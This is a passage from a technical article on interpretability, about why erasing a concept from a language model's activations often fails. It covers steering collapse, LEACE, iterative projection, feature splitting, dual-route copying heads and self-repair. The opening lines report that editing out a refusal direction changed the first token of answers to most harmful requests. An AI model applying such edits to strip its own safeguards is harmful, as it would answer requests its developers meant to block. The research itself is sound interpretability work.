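Emotion is also hard to remove because it is spread over a whole text. At normal strength, the centred edit changed the top-ranked token at only 5 to 15% of the positions in stories for the targeted emotion. Refusal usually appears in the first few words of an answer. When the same method targeted refusal, it changed the first token for 70 to 97% of harmful requests, although one model often deflected the request later in its answer.

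### When the text collapses into repetition

The same subtraction can also produce a breakdown. A footprint contains some negative numbers, and subtracting a negative number raises a word's score. Suppose the quarrel story has a fifth candidate, "here", with a score 5 below that of "angry", so the software would almost never draw it. If the edit raises "here" by 2 at normal strength, "shouting" still ranks first. At triple strength, the edit raises "here" by 6, which gives it 89% of the probability. The footprint is fixed, so if the cosine stays about the same at the next step, "here" gets a similar boost and may rank first again.

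To predict when this will happen, Dang and Ngo divide the spread of the edit's changes across the vocabulary by the spread of the model's own scores. They call this ratio the collapse index. When it is far below 1, the edit changes which token scores highest mainly where two tokens were already close. When it is about 1 or higher, the same few tokens can score highest in almost any context.

In 144 tests with refusal directions, the average index exceeded 1 only in the six that applied the standard direction to Gemma-2-9B. About half of the outputs in those six tests collapsed, one of them into "Here's the truth: Here Here Here", compared with an average of 0.6% in the other 138. However, only one model crossed the threshold of 1, and a fifth of its outputs collapsed even at three-quarters strength, where the index was about 0.77. Centring the direction reduced the collapse rate at full strength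 from 50% to 1%, so the main cause was the direction's overlap with the component that all texts share.

This also accounts for the +470% in the emotion table. With the standard direction at triple strength, Gemma-2-9B repeated emotion words in loops, so an edit meant to suppress those words made them more frequent. This could happen because, in the formula, a negative cosine turns the subtraction into an addition, which raises the scores of words it would otherwise lower.

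Unlearning can fail in the same two ways. One common method, gradient ascent, repeatedly lowers the probability of the target answer. Li and colleagues found that it first moved probability to close alternatives and later ruined the text. When they asked about the professions of a fictional author's parents, the model wrote "always" over and over. This output scored 0.00 on three standard measures, which counts as perfect forgetting. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) obtained similar results in *ReLearn* on a set of invented private facts. By their measure, a model trained with gradient ascent forgot all of the facts, but its answers scored only 1.01 for fluency on a scale from 1 to 5.

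### What silence would require

A model normally stops when the software draws the end-of-text token, which has a score like any other token in the vocabulary. To fall silent, the model would have to give this token a high probability at that point in the text. Suppressing a concept doesn't do this unless the edit also happens to raise the end-of-text token's score a lot. For example, if the token has a probability of 0.001 in the middle of the quarrel story, banning "angry" raises it only to 0.0025.

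The single most likely answer from a language model can be an empty one, even if the model usually produces text. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports a search for the most probable complete answer to each of 1,000 prompts. For LLaMA-7B, an early model from Meta, that answer was empty about 70% of the time. A second search, which excluded empty answers, returned a typesetting command that closes a block of code for 17.2% of the prompts. An open-ended question has many good answers, and each one is very unlikely because the probability is split among them. The empty answer needs only one token. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) likewise finds that empty answers are most probable relative to real ones when the prompt is open-ended. But the good answers together can still be far more probable than the empty one, and software that draws one token at a time will then usually produce one of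 them.

Developers can train a model to output silence. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (2026) explains that full-duplex speech models, which listen and speak at the same time, fill the gaps between words with padding tokens. They stay quiet by predicting a token that has no sound. Choosing when to stay quiet is difficult. *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (2026) tested whether models that listen to speech would output a silence marker when nobody needed a reply. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters rarely used the marker, and none was right in more than 22.1% of these cases. A model with 72 billion parameters was right in 83.2%, but only because it used the marker for most inputs, and its overall score was 9.6.

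Chatbots can also learn to abstain by writing something like "I don't know". This reply is still text that training has made likely, and removing a concept's direction does not teach a model to write it.

Researchers who want to erase a concept usually don't want silence anyway. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, require an erased model to be "seamless", meaning that it should still write fluent text when a prompt concerns the erased concept. It should also lack the knowledge, keep its other abilities and withstand attempts to extract what it has lost. Their target is a model that writes like a novice. To train it, they run the original model with an introduction that presents the writer as an expert on the subject, and again with one that presents the writer as a novice. They then adjust the probability of each possible next token:

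new probability ∝ old probability × (probability for a novice / probability for an expert)^η

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and η sets the strength. If "Fresnel" is four times as likely from an expert on lighthouses as from a novice, then at η = 1 its weight falls to a quarter. These adjustments change with the context, unlike the footprint of a direction, so they can lower an ordinary word's weight where it would reveal expert knowledge and leave it unchanged elsewhere.

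In Zephyr-7B, this method reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 64.4% to 29.7%, where guessing would give 25%. To measure fluency, Gandikota and colleagues used a second model to calculate the text's perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable. Perplexity rose from 6.0 to 10.9, compared with about 25 for two rival methods. But predictable text is not always fluent. In Llama 3 8B, one rival method lowered perplexity from 9.1 to 4.1, though the damaged model probably did not write better than the original. Xu and colleagues found a perplexity of only 1.33 for the gradient-ascent model that scored 1.01 for fluency, because repetitive text is easy to predict.

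Xu and colleagues want an erased model's answer to omit the fact, address the question and read fluently. If someone asks how fans can contact Priya Gupta, the model should say something like "through conventional electronic communication channels" rather than give her email address or produce gibberish such as "at at". After training on such vague answers, a model forgot 88% of the private facts by their measure and scored 4.94 out of 5 for fluency.

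A vague answer hides an email address because nobody can reconstruct the address from a general description. Vagueness is riskier for hiding a concept, since most readers will know what even a vague phrase like "a tower that warns ships" means. The measure of forgetting used by Xu and colleagues could miss such a paraphrase, because it counts a fact as forgotten if the answer contains too few of the key names and terms, and a paraphrase may contain none.

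## Redundant storage: one meaning in several places

Competition between word scores can produce a paraphrase even if the model stores the concept in only one place. But the model may also store the concept redundantly, in more than one direction, component, layer or token position. Suppressing it in one place then leaves it usable from another.

### Copies, spread codes and related representations

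A model may hold duplicate copies of a concept, each sufficient by itself. Experiments on refusal, for instance, have found more than one direction that controls it. Copies may also sit at different tokens. After the words "the keeper of the lighthouse climbed", the residual stream may carry the lighthouse concept at both "lighthouse" and "climbed", because an attention head has copied it forward. The model would then stop using the concept only if both copies were removed. A concept can also survive the removal of one copy through self-repair, in which later components offset part of an ablation, so researchers testing for duplicates have to remove each copy alone and then both together.

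A model can also spread a single representation of a concept over many units. Suppose a concept adds 0.1 to each of 100 entries of the residual stream. A component that sums these entries gets an extra 10 when the concept is present. If researchers cancel the change in any ten entries, the component still gets an extra 9, so the model seems to store several copies of the concept when it has only one. But the 100 changes also form one vector, and directional ablation along that vector removes them all. Whether a concept looks redundant therefore depends on whether researchers edit single entries or directions.

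Finally, a model may have related representations with different functions. One might register that a text is about a lighthouse, while another prepares the word "lighthouse" for output. In the rhyme experiment, the rabbit features were preparing a word well before the model wrote it. If an edit removes only the representation that prepares the word, the model can still prepare other words for the same thing. It may therefore paraphrase, even though the two representations are not copies and neither can replace the other.

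### What removing the mean difference guarantees

Erasure prevents a specified class of methods from recovering a concept from a model's activations. The best-understood of these methods are linear classifiers. They multiply each entry of an activation by a fixed weight, then add the products and a constant to get a score for how likely the concept is to be present.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. For a yes-or-no concept, the two classes are texts with the concept and texts without it. A constant guess gives every text the same score, and a classifier beats it by having a lower average loss, which is the penalty for wrong scores. The theorem covers every convex loss, meaning one where the penalty for the average of two scores is never more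 than the average of their penalties. This includes cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers.

One half of the proof takes three steps:

1. A linear classifier's average score over a class equals the score it gives to the class mean.
2. Because the loss is convex, the classifier's average loss over a class is at least as high as if it gave every member that average score.
3. If the class means are equal, the average score is the same for both classes. The classifier therefore does no better than giving that one score to every text, which is a constant guess.

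For the other half, suppose the means differ. Adding a small linear term along their difference to the best constant guess lowers the cross-entropy, so some linear classifier does better than that guess.

One directional ablation can therefore remove all the linear information about a yes-or-no concept. In the first toy example, the averages were (4, 4.5) with lighthouses and (1, 0.5) without, which gave u = (0.6, 0.8). Their components along u are 6 and 1, and subtracting 6u from the first average and 1u from the second leaves (0.4, −0.3) in both cases. The averages are guaranteed to match only at the layer and position of the edit, and only for the texts used to compute them.

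Many edits make the class means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least on average, among edits that apply a fixed matrix and add a fixed vector. For a yes-or-no concept, its formula reduces to

h' = h − (w·(h − μ))d

Here d is the difference between the class means and μ is the average over all texts. The vector w holds weights that account for how the entries vary together, scaled so that w·d = 1. Directional ablation has the same form, with μ = 0 and w = d/|d|². The two methods therefore move activations along the same line but by different amounts.

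LEACE is not necessarily better at changing what a model does. In preliminary tests by Marshall and colleagues, LEACE did not improve control over refusal and often made it worse. They suggest that their directions may have been flawed or that linear methods may not fully erase refusal.

### Why repeated projection takes many rounds

An earlier method had to remove dozens of directions, which is puzzling if one is enough. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method, called iterative nullspace projection. The method trains a linear classifier to detect a concept and removes the direction that the classifier uses. It then repeats both steps on what remains until no new classifier does better than guessing the most common class.

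Ravfogel and colleagues tested the iterative method on word vectors, using the 7,500 most "male" and 7,500 most "female" words as ranked along the direction from "she" to "he". A linear classifier initially told the two groups apart with 100% accuracy. Removing ten directions based on hand-picked pairs, such as "woman" and "man", reduced this to 80.7%. Ten rounds of the iterative method reduced it to 54.4%, and 35 rounds to 49.3%, which is about chance. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions carry information about gender.

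The theorem suggests that many rounds are needed because each one usually removes only part of the mean difference, so the number of rounds is not a count of copies. A classifier's direction usually differs from the mean difference because training also steers it away from entries that vary for unrelated reasons. Removing that direction takes out only the part of the mean difference that lies along it. For example, if the two have a cosine of 0.6, then √(1 − 0.6²), or 80%, of the mean difference's length remains after the first round. If the cosine stayed the same, 11% would remain after ten rounds.

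Direct comparisons support this explanation. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information (18 classes) from single layers of BERT, an older Google language model. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of classes. Iterative projection removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by guessing the most common class. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of iterative projection with a single projection along the mean difference. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the rest of the space less, although the iterative method did better on a standard test of gender associations.

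Meanings associated with the erased concept can survive either method. After 35 rounds, Ravfogel and colleagues found that professions were still close to other words that had originally leaned the same way, male or female. The correlation between a profession's original lean and that of its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. "Chemist" may still be close to other science words that leaned male. Similarly, removing a lighthouse direction may leave harbours, fog and rocks in place, and a model could use these to describe a lighthouse.

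### Meaning that survives when the averages match

Equal averages can hide a concept from linear classifiers without removing it. Suppose each activation has two entries. Texts with the concept give (2, 0) or (−2, 0) equally often, and texts without it give (0, 2) or (0, −2) equally often. Both averages are (0, 0), so there is no mean difference to remove. But a classifier that compares the absolute values of the two entries can always identify the concept, because the first is larger only when the concept is present.

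The same four points show why the theorem concerns loss rather than the share of correct answers. The rule "present if the first entry is above 1" applies a cut-off to a linear score and classifies three of the four points correctly. But that score still does no better than a constant guess under a convex loss, because its large error at (−2, 0) adds at least as much loss as the score removes at the other points.

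Rankings can also reveal the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be useful for ranking texts with the concept above texts without it, even when the two groups have equal means. Suppose texts with the concept score 1 three times out of four and −3 the fourth time, while the others always score 0. Both averages are 0, but a text with the concept outranks one without it in 75% of comparisons.

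A transformer could decode the four-point example with ordinary computation. An MLP layer needs only four stored patterns, one for each sign of each entry, to compute the sizes of the two entries. It can then write the difference between those sizes into the residual stream along a new direction, where a linear classifier could read the concept again one layer after the edit that hid it.

Erasing a concept at one layer is therefore not enough. Belrose and colleagues erase it from the input to every layer in turn, computing each layer's averages only after editing the earlier layers, because those edits change what later layers receive. When they erased part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B this way, the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random directions left the error at 0.69, and a predictor based only on token frequencies would score 2.90.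 The model clearly depends on linear information about parts of speech, but that is a much broader target than a concept like "lighthouse". Belrose and colleagues call for tests on narrower concepts that also examine the model's behaviour.

A concept can also survive ablation because its direction changes with the context. Suppose the lighthouse concept shifts activations by (1, 0) in travel writing and by (0, 1) in physics problems, and both kinds of text are equally common. The pooled mean difference is then (0.5, 0.5). Ablating its direction leaves a shift of (0.5, −0.5) in travel writing and (−0.5, 0.5) in physics problems. The two shifts cancel on average, so a linear classifier trained on the mixture can't detect the concept. A decoder that is also given the context still can, since each shift keeps 71% of its original length. A language model often has this information from the rest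 of the text.

Removing both (1, 0) and (0, 1) would erase the concept in both contexts, but it would also delete everything else the model represents with those two entries. Each additional context might require removing another direction.

Ravfogel and colleagues warned that this could happen with real data. Gender might be undetectable across a whole set of biographies but detectable among the nurses alone. To reduce this risk, they trained each round's classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* draws the same distinction between hiding a concept in the pooled data and hiding it within each group.

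A result from Belrose and colleagues fits this pattern. They erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies and measured the gap between how often a classifier correctly identified men's and women's professions. Erasure reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the erased vectors raised it to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. Gender may have remained readable within professions, but details that tend to differ between men's and women's biographies could also have caused the rise.

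### Erasing what nonlinear readers can find

A neural network can easily find some of the information that survives linear erasure. After 35 rounds of iterative projection, linear classifiers predicted gender no better than chance, but a small neural network that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on the same word vectors recovered it with 85.0% accuracy. Another kind of nonlinear classifier also did no better than chance, so one classifier's failure does not show that a concept is gone.

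Nonlinear erasure methods are meant to keep neural networks from detecting a concept in a model's activations. *Shielded Representations* (2023) introduced iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), which trains a neural network to detect the concept. It then moves each activation to a point where the network gives equal probability to the concept being present or absent, and repeats the process with new networks. The direction of the move depends on the activation, whereas directional ablation uses the same direction for every activation.

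Moving activations freely can damage other information. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) therefore restricts each edit to directions in which similar, unedited activations already vary. Its strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes the two directions along which the spread of the activations differs most between the classes. In the four-point example, these are the two axes, so removing them would erase the concept and everything else in the plane.

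Avitan and colleagues compared the methods on activations from the middle layers of 13 language models. In each model, they tried to erase gender, the safety of a response, and sycophancy (a tendency to tell users what they want to hear), which gave 39 combinations of model and concept. After each edit, they trained a new neural network to detect the concept. They defined leakage as the network's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, in percentage points. They also limited how far accuracy could fall on a related concept that the edit was meant to preserve, such as profession when erasing gender.

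| Method | Leakage with a loss of up to 1 point on the preserved concept | Leakage with a loss of up to 5 points | Combinations at chance with a loss of up to 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 14.1 | 13.7 | 8 of 39 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 9.4 | 4 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |

The averages include only the combinations in which a method stayed within the limit, which MANCE++ did in 33 of 39 at the stricter limit. The paper gives conflicting counts for Obliviator, another nonlinear method, so its row is uncertain. Obliviator can also change the number of entries in an activation, in which case researchers cannot put the result back into a running model.

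The need for nonlinear erasure depends on the concept. According to Avitan and colleagues, linear methods could already erase sycophancy. Gender was the hardest concept to erase because it is correlated with profession. MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance in only 3 of the 13 models with a loss of up to 1 point, and in 12 with a loss of up to 5 points.

A measured leakage of zero still doesn't guarantee that the information is gone. Avitan and colleagues say they measured leakage with one kind of detecting network (two layers and 128 hidden units), and a stronger one might find more. For methods that work in steps, they reported whichever step had the lowest leakage on the test data, which makes those methods look better than they would on fresh data. They also tested what a network could read from the activations rather than what the language models would write after the edit, and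 a detecting network may use information that the language model never uses.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear reader without damaging the activations, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the concept could be present in encrypted form. Without the key, no efficient reader could decode it, and researchers could not tell which part of the activation to remove.

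### Why one feature is rarely the whole concept

Sparse autoencoders provide named features to suppress, but a feature with the right name may cover only part of a concept. One reason is feature splitting, in which an autoencoder with a large dictionary replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones. Instead of one lighthouse feature, it may learn separate features for lighthouses on rocky coasts, in paintings, and as metaphors, so ablating the first leaves the other two intact.

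Another reason is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a more general one. Suppose the model adds one unit along a direction b for any building, and one unit along a perpendicular direction l if the building is a lighthouse. An autoencoder with separate features for b and l needs a total activity of 2 to reconstruct the activation for a lighthouse. A single feature pointing along b + l can do so with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. Because training penalises activity, the autoencoder tends to learn the combined feature and leave the general building feature inactive on lighthouses.

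Ablating the building feature does nothing on a text about a lighthouse, because the combined feature for lighthouses already contains the information that a lighthouse is a building. The building feature still appears to represent all buildings, since it is active on houses, castles and barns.

Splitting and absorption result from how the autoencoder divides up the activations, so both can occur even when the model uses a single direction for buildings. A failed edit to one feature is therefore weak evidence that the model itself stores the concept more than once.

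Deng and colleagues compared single features with groups of features in Gemma 2 2B. In questions about countries, they switched off the features for one country and strengthened those for another to make the model answer about the second country. This worked 83% of the time with the single most influential feature for each country and 96% of the time with whole groups. Changing the property asked about, such as the capital or the currency, worked 83% of the time with single features and 93% with groups. Changing both the country and the property worked 75% of the time with single features and 90% with groups.

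Editing whole groups worked better than editing single features, but this does not show that the features in a group are duplicates. Deng and colleagues built the groups by linking features in neighbouring layers whose activity correlated above 0.9 across a prompt. Since the residual stream carries vectors forward, two linked features may be the same signal at successive layers. Group edits also act at several layers rather than one, so they may have done better because they stopped later layers from writing the signal again. The experiment also suppressed one concept while amplifying another, so its success rates do not measure suppression alone.

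Even a whole group of features may represent something other than its label. When Deng and colleagues tried to make the model answer with the past tense of "sink", it produced "sought" and "slid". They suggest that the features they had labeled "sink" may instead have represented words beginning with "s". Suppressing such a group could block the word "sink" while leaving the model able to paraphrase the idea of sinking.

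### Do synonyms share the same neurons?

If a model stored a separate copy of a concept for each of its words, suppressing the copy for "angry" would leave the copy for "furious" intact. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) report evidence against such separate copies for emotions. They studied models that accept both sound and text, and looked for neurons that respond to the same label in both. A neuron here is one of the stored patterns in an MLP layer, and its activity measures how strongly the input matches the pattern.

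For each emotion, the researchers ranked the neurons by how much more active they were for that emotion than for the others. They did this once with recordings of emotional speech and once with sentences such as "The speaker feels angry", and kept the neurons near the top of both rankings. They then repeated the text ranking in Qwen2.5-Omni with synonyms, replacing "angry" with "furious", "happy" with "joyful" and "sad" with "sorrowful".

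The new sets largely matched the old ones. Their Jaccard index (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one) averaged 0.52 to 0.53 for the same emotion, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for different emotions. For two sets of equal size, an index of 0.52 means they share about 68% of their neurons.

The two sets also had similar effects. Switching off the neurons from the original words reduced the model's accuracy at recognising emotion in speech by 8.7 to 18.6%, relative to its normal level. Switching off the neurons from the synonyms reduced it by 8.1 to 16.1%, and switching off random neurons reduced it by 2.2 to 3.9%. Accuracy on other tasks fell by 3.7 to 7.4%, so the effect was not limited to emotion. Lin and colleagues conclude that, at least in this model and task, the neurons track the emotion rather than the word.

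Since only the text changed, the original and synonym sets were both drawn from the same top-ranked neurons for speech. This shared filter would have increased their overlap even if the two text rankings had little in common. Comparing the text rankings alone would better test whether "angry" and "furious" share neurons.

Speech and text overlapped less. Between the 100 most distinctive neurons for speech and the 100 for text, the Jaccard index averaged 0.174 for the same emotion (about 30 shared neurons) and 0.113 for mismatched emotions. The model therefore seems to represent each emotion with some shared neurons and many that favour speech or text.

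The synonym result suggests that editing such neurons would affect several words for an emotion at once, unlike editing the score of one word. But the model answered multiple-choice questions with a letter, so the test did not show whether a model could still write "her father was furious" using neurons outside the shared set after researchers switch off the ones they identified using "angry".

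## Rerouting: routes already running and parts that take over

After an edit removes a model's lighthouse signal, another part of the model may still supply the meaning behind "tower that warns ships". If that part already supplied the meaning before the edit, it is a parallel route. If it contributes more because of the edit, the increase is called recruitment. The output can be identical in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers have to measure what each component contributes with and without the edit.

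Suppose two components raise the score of words about lighthouses, an early one by 6 and a later one by 2, for a total of 8. If researchers remove the early component and the total falls to 2, the later component is a parallel route whose contribution has not changed. If the total falls only to 5, the later component's contribution has risen from 2 to 5, and the extra 3 comes from recruitment.

### How later layers write a concept back

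A concept can return after an edit even if no other part of the model changes its behavior to compensate. Suppose researchers subtract the component along the lighthouse direction u at layer 10, but only at the last token of "At night the keeper climbed the stairs of the". Earlier layers may have written the same signal at "keeper", which the edit doesn't touch. At layer 15, an attention head working at the last token reads the vector at "keeper" and adds part of it to the last token's residual stream, which then has a component along u again. The head adds the same vector in the unedited model, but it makes little difference there because the last token already carries the signal.

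Subtracting the component at every position in layer 10 blocks this path but leaves others open. A later MLP layer may store a pattern that matches a keeper, a staircase and a night scene, and the vector it adds may point along u.

For this reason, the ablation in *From Behavior to Mechanism* covered all 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B, although the direction came from layer 40 alone. It targeted the model's habit of answering with a clarifying question when asked for something mildly awkward, such as a message with an unkind premise. The ablation reduced these answers from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 out of 50 in the other. The experiment had no one-layer edit for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the later layers would have written back. But such writing back can't easily explain the remaining 9 and 5 answers, because the ablation also removed what later layers wrote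 along the direction. Those answers probably depended on other directions.

### Two routes for copying text

The clearest case of paraphrase after an internal edit comes from copying experiments, where a parallel route probably explains it. A person has to copy a random string of letters one letter at a time, but can copy a meaningful sentence several words at a time. Psychologists describe two similar routes for reading aloud, one that turns letters into sounds and one that goes from the whole word to its meaning. Damage to the first can cause deep dyslexia. One patient read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school", so he evidently understood the words but couldn't sound them out.

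Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for two such routes in four language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Earlier research had found induction heads, attention heads that copy text one token at a time. When a token appears for the second time, an induction head looks back to the token that followed it the first time and makes that token more likely. Feucht and colleagues suspected that other heads copy whole words, and searched for them in four steps:

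1. They wrote a prompt with a string of random tokens followed by a name of several tokens. After a line break, the prompt repeated the random tokens and the first token of the name. If the name was "waxwing", which the model reads as "w", "ax" and "wing", the prompt ended with "w".
2. They made a second version in which new random tokens replaced everything before the line break, so the model had nothing to copy.
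3. They ran the model on the second version but gave one head the output it had produced on the first. They did this only at the last random token, just before the final "w".
4. They measured how much this raised the probability of "ax".

At the position of the swap, the next token is "w", so a head that copies single tokens would make only "w" more likely. A head that makes "ax" more likely one step later is probably carrying information about the whole word. The head's concept-copying score is the average rise in the probability of that later token over 1,024 names. To calculate a token-copying score, the researchers replaced the name with random tokens and measured the rise in the probability of the next token.

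A head might also score well on the first test by copying several tokens at once, whatever they mean. To check this, the researchers measured the rise for the second of two random tokens. The largest effects with random tokens were at most a third as large as those for names, which suggests that the concept-copying heads copy meaningful units.

Few heads ranked high on both scores, and the two groups attended to different tokens. When Llama-2-7B was about to copy "windowpane", whose tokens are "window", "p" and "ane", the token-copying heads attended to "window" and the concept-copying heads to "ane". Other studies have found that models tend to gather the meaning of a word at its last token. Some heads, however, attended to both "window" and "ane".

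### What each route can do alone

To find out what the two groups of heads do, Feucht and colleagues gave the models pairs of lists. The first list had ten words. The second gave the first nine matching words, and the model had to supply the tenth. Depending on the task, the matching word was an English translation, a synonym, an antonym, the same word in capitals or the same word unchanged. In another task, the model had to copy random tokens. The researchers then mean-ablated the highest-scoring heads in one group or the other, replacing their outputs with averages from 1,024 unrelated documents.

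| Task | Llama-2-7B without concept-copying heads | Llama-2-7B without token-copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | accuracy falls | little change |
| Copying random tokens | little change | copying fails |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |
| Writing English words in capitals | little change | little change |

Each ablation damaged a task that the other spared, so the two groups of heads do different work. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. If only the translation task had suffered, the reason might have been that it was harder. Neither ablation damaged the copying of English words, as one would expect if either route is enough for it.

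Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved much like Llama-2-7B, although removing the concept-copying heads from OLMo-2-7B also impaired the copying of random tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, however, removing the token-copying heads also reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms, which the other route should have handled. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation, but they suggest that the two routes may not have fully separated in Pythia because it was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other models were trained on at least 2 trillion.

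Another experiment tested whether the concept-copying heads carry a meaning rather than a word. The researchers recorded the output of these heads while Llama-2-7B translated a word from Spanish to Italian, then inserted it while the model translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model often translated the first word into Chinese instead, so if the Spanish word meant "child", it wrote the Chinese word for "child". Swapping the output of a different group of heads, which help the model represent the task, could change the output language without changing the meaning. The model can therefore express what the concept-copying heads pass on in more than one wording.

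### Paraphrase when verbatim copying fails

A model without its token-copying heads should still receive the meaning of a passage but lose its exact wording. Feucht and colleagues ablated the top 32 of these heads in models, showed them a sentence twice and prompted them to write it again. In the sentence, a commentator rereads his own comments "not without pleasure" and catches himself "borrowing a kind of opalescent light from my poet's fiery orb".

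Llama-2-7B paraphrased the sentence and lost some detail. It left out the pleasure, changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and "in many cases" to "many times", and mentioned the orb before the light. OLMo-2-7B kept the pleasure and the light, but its commentator reread the poet's lines rather than his own comments. Pythia-6.9B started well but then changed the meaning, writing that the commentator found his comments generally true and agreed with them. Pythia copied the sentence almost word for word only when the researchers removed 16 heads instead of 32 and supplied more of the beginning.

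Another test used a short Python program with a loop that collects every second item of a list. Llama-3-8B rewrote it as a list comprehension, a one-line form that does the same thing. No other model produced a working equivalent. Llama-2-7B also wrote a list comprehension, but its version took items out of nested lists, which the original program did not do.

The same ablation gave mixed results on a list of ten unrelated words. Llama-3-8B copied the words but dropped the numbering. Llama-2-7B wrote sentences containing some of the words. OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B copied none of them, and Pythia repeated a line about a dictionary. A list of unrelated words has little overall meaning to preserve, so the concept route may have had less information to use.

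These examples show that a model can paraphrase after an internal edit, but Feucht and colleagues don't report how often it does. They also chose 32 heads because that number brought out the effect without stopping the models from copying altogether.

The edit also blocked verbatim copying rather than a concept. It did not target light, poets or even-numbered items, and it left intact the heads that carry word meanings. In this respect it is more like banning exact wording than removing a lighthouse direction. Removing the concept-copying heads is closer to suppressing a concept. In the list tasks, removing them made the models worse at producing translations and synonyms, and therefore less able to re-express a meaning in new words.

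The concept route evidently works before the edit, since translation in the unedited model depends on it. The accuracy figures don't show whether its heads also contribute more once the token-copying heads are removed. Removing both groups together would be a useful further test. If English copying then failed, that would confirm that each route had been compensating for the loss of the other.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

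Researchers first described recruitment in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it continues prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gave a higher probability to the right name, "Mary" in this example, than to the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences.

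Three heads in the later layers, called name mover heads, did most of the final step, which is to attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of these heads with averages from sentences about other people, other heads that did not normally copy the name on this task began to do so. The researchers called these backup name mover heads. They also found two negative name mover heads, which lower the score of the name they attend to. They speculated that these heads make the model's prediction less confident, which reduces its training loss when it is wrong.

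One possible explanation for the backup heads was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not a necessary cause. Their 7-billion-parameter model followed the design of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, and they tested it on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays professionally (baseball).

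For each layer, they measured its direct effect, the amount by which its own output raises the score of the model's top answer. They then replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the score fell. For most layers and prompts, the score fell by less than the direct effect, even though later layers also lost the information they would have received from the replaced layer.

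Later layers compensated in two ways. In one example, after the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 raised the score more than before. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Several late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from the MLP layers lowering the score less.

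That second response is a weak form of taking over. If an MLP layer lowers the score of "baseball" by 1 instead of 3, the score ends up 2 higher, but the layer still doesn't support that answer. Layer 20 is a better candidate for having taken over, because its support for the answer grew.

### Why repair is partial and noisy

The early studies looked at narrow tasks, but Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly raises the score by 0.5, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

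Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Later components sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes overcompensated, so that the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to follow simple rules or have a single explanation, and identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

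The first is the normalisation before the unembedding. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and scales up everything left in the stream. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15, of which the head contributed 0.5. Removing the head would lower the score to 14.5, but if the normalisation makes every score 2% larger, the score ends up at about 14.8, a loss of 0.2 instead of 0.5. By a rough estimate, this rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers.

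No component has taken over here. As with ablation after the last layer, the rescaling does not change how the words are ranked, so it does not help explain paraphrase when the software always picks the top-ranked token.

The second mechanism is anti-erasure. Suppose an early head raises a token's score by 2, and a later neuron that reads the head's output lowers it by 1.4, for a net gain of 0.6. If researchers remove the head, the neuron's effect disappears too, because it depended on the head's output. The score falls by 0.6 rather than 2, which counts as 1.4 of self-repair, although neither component now raises the token's score. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of the anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, one neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer offset at least 10% of a head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined.

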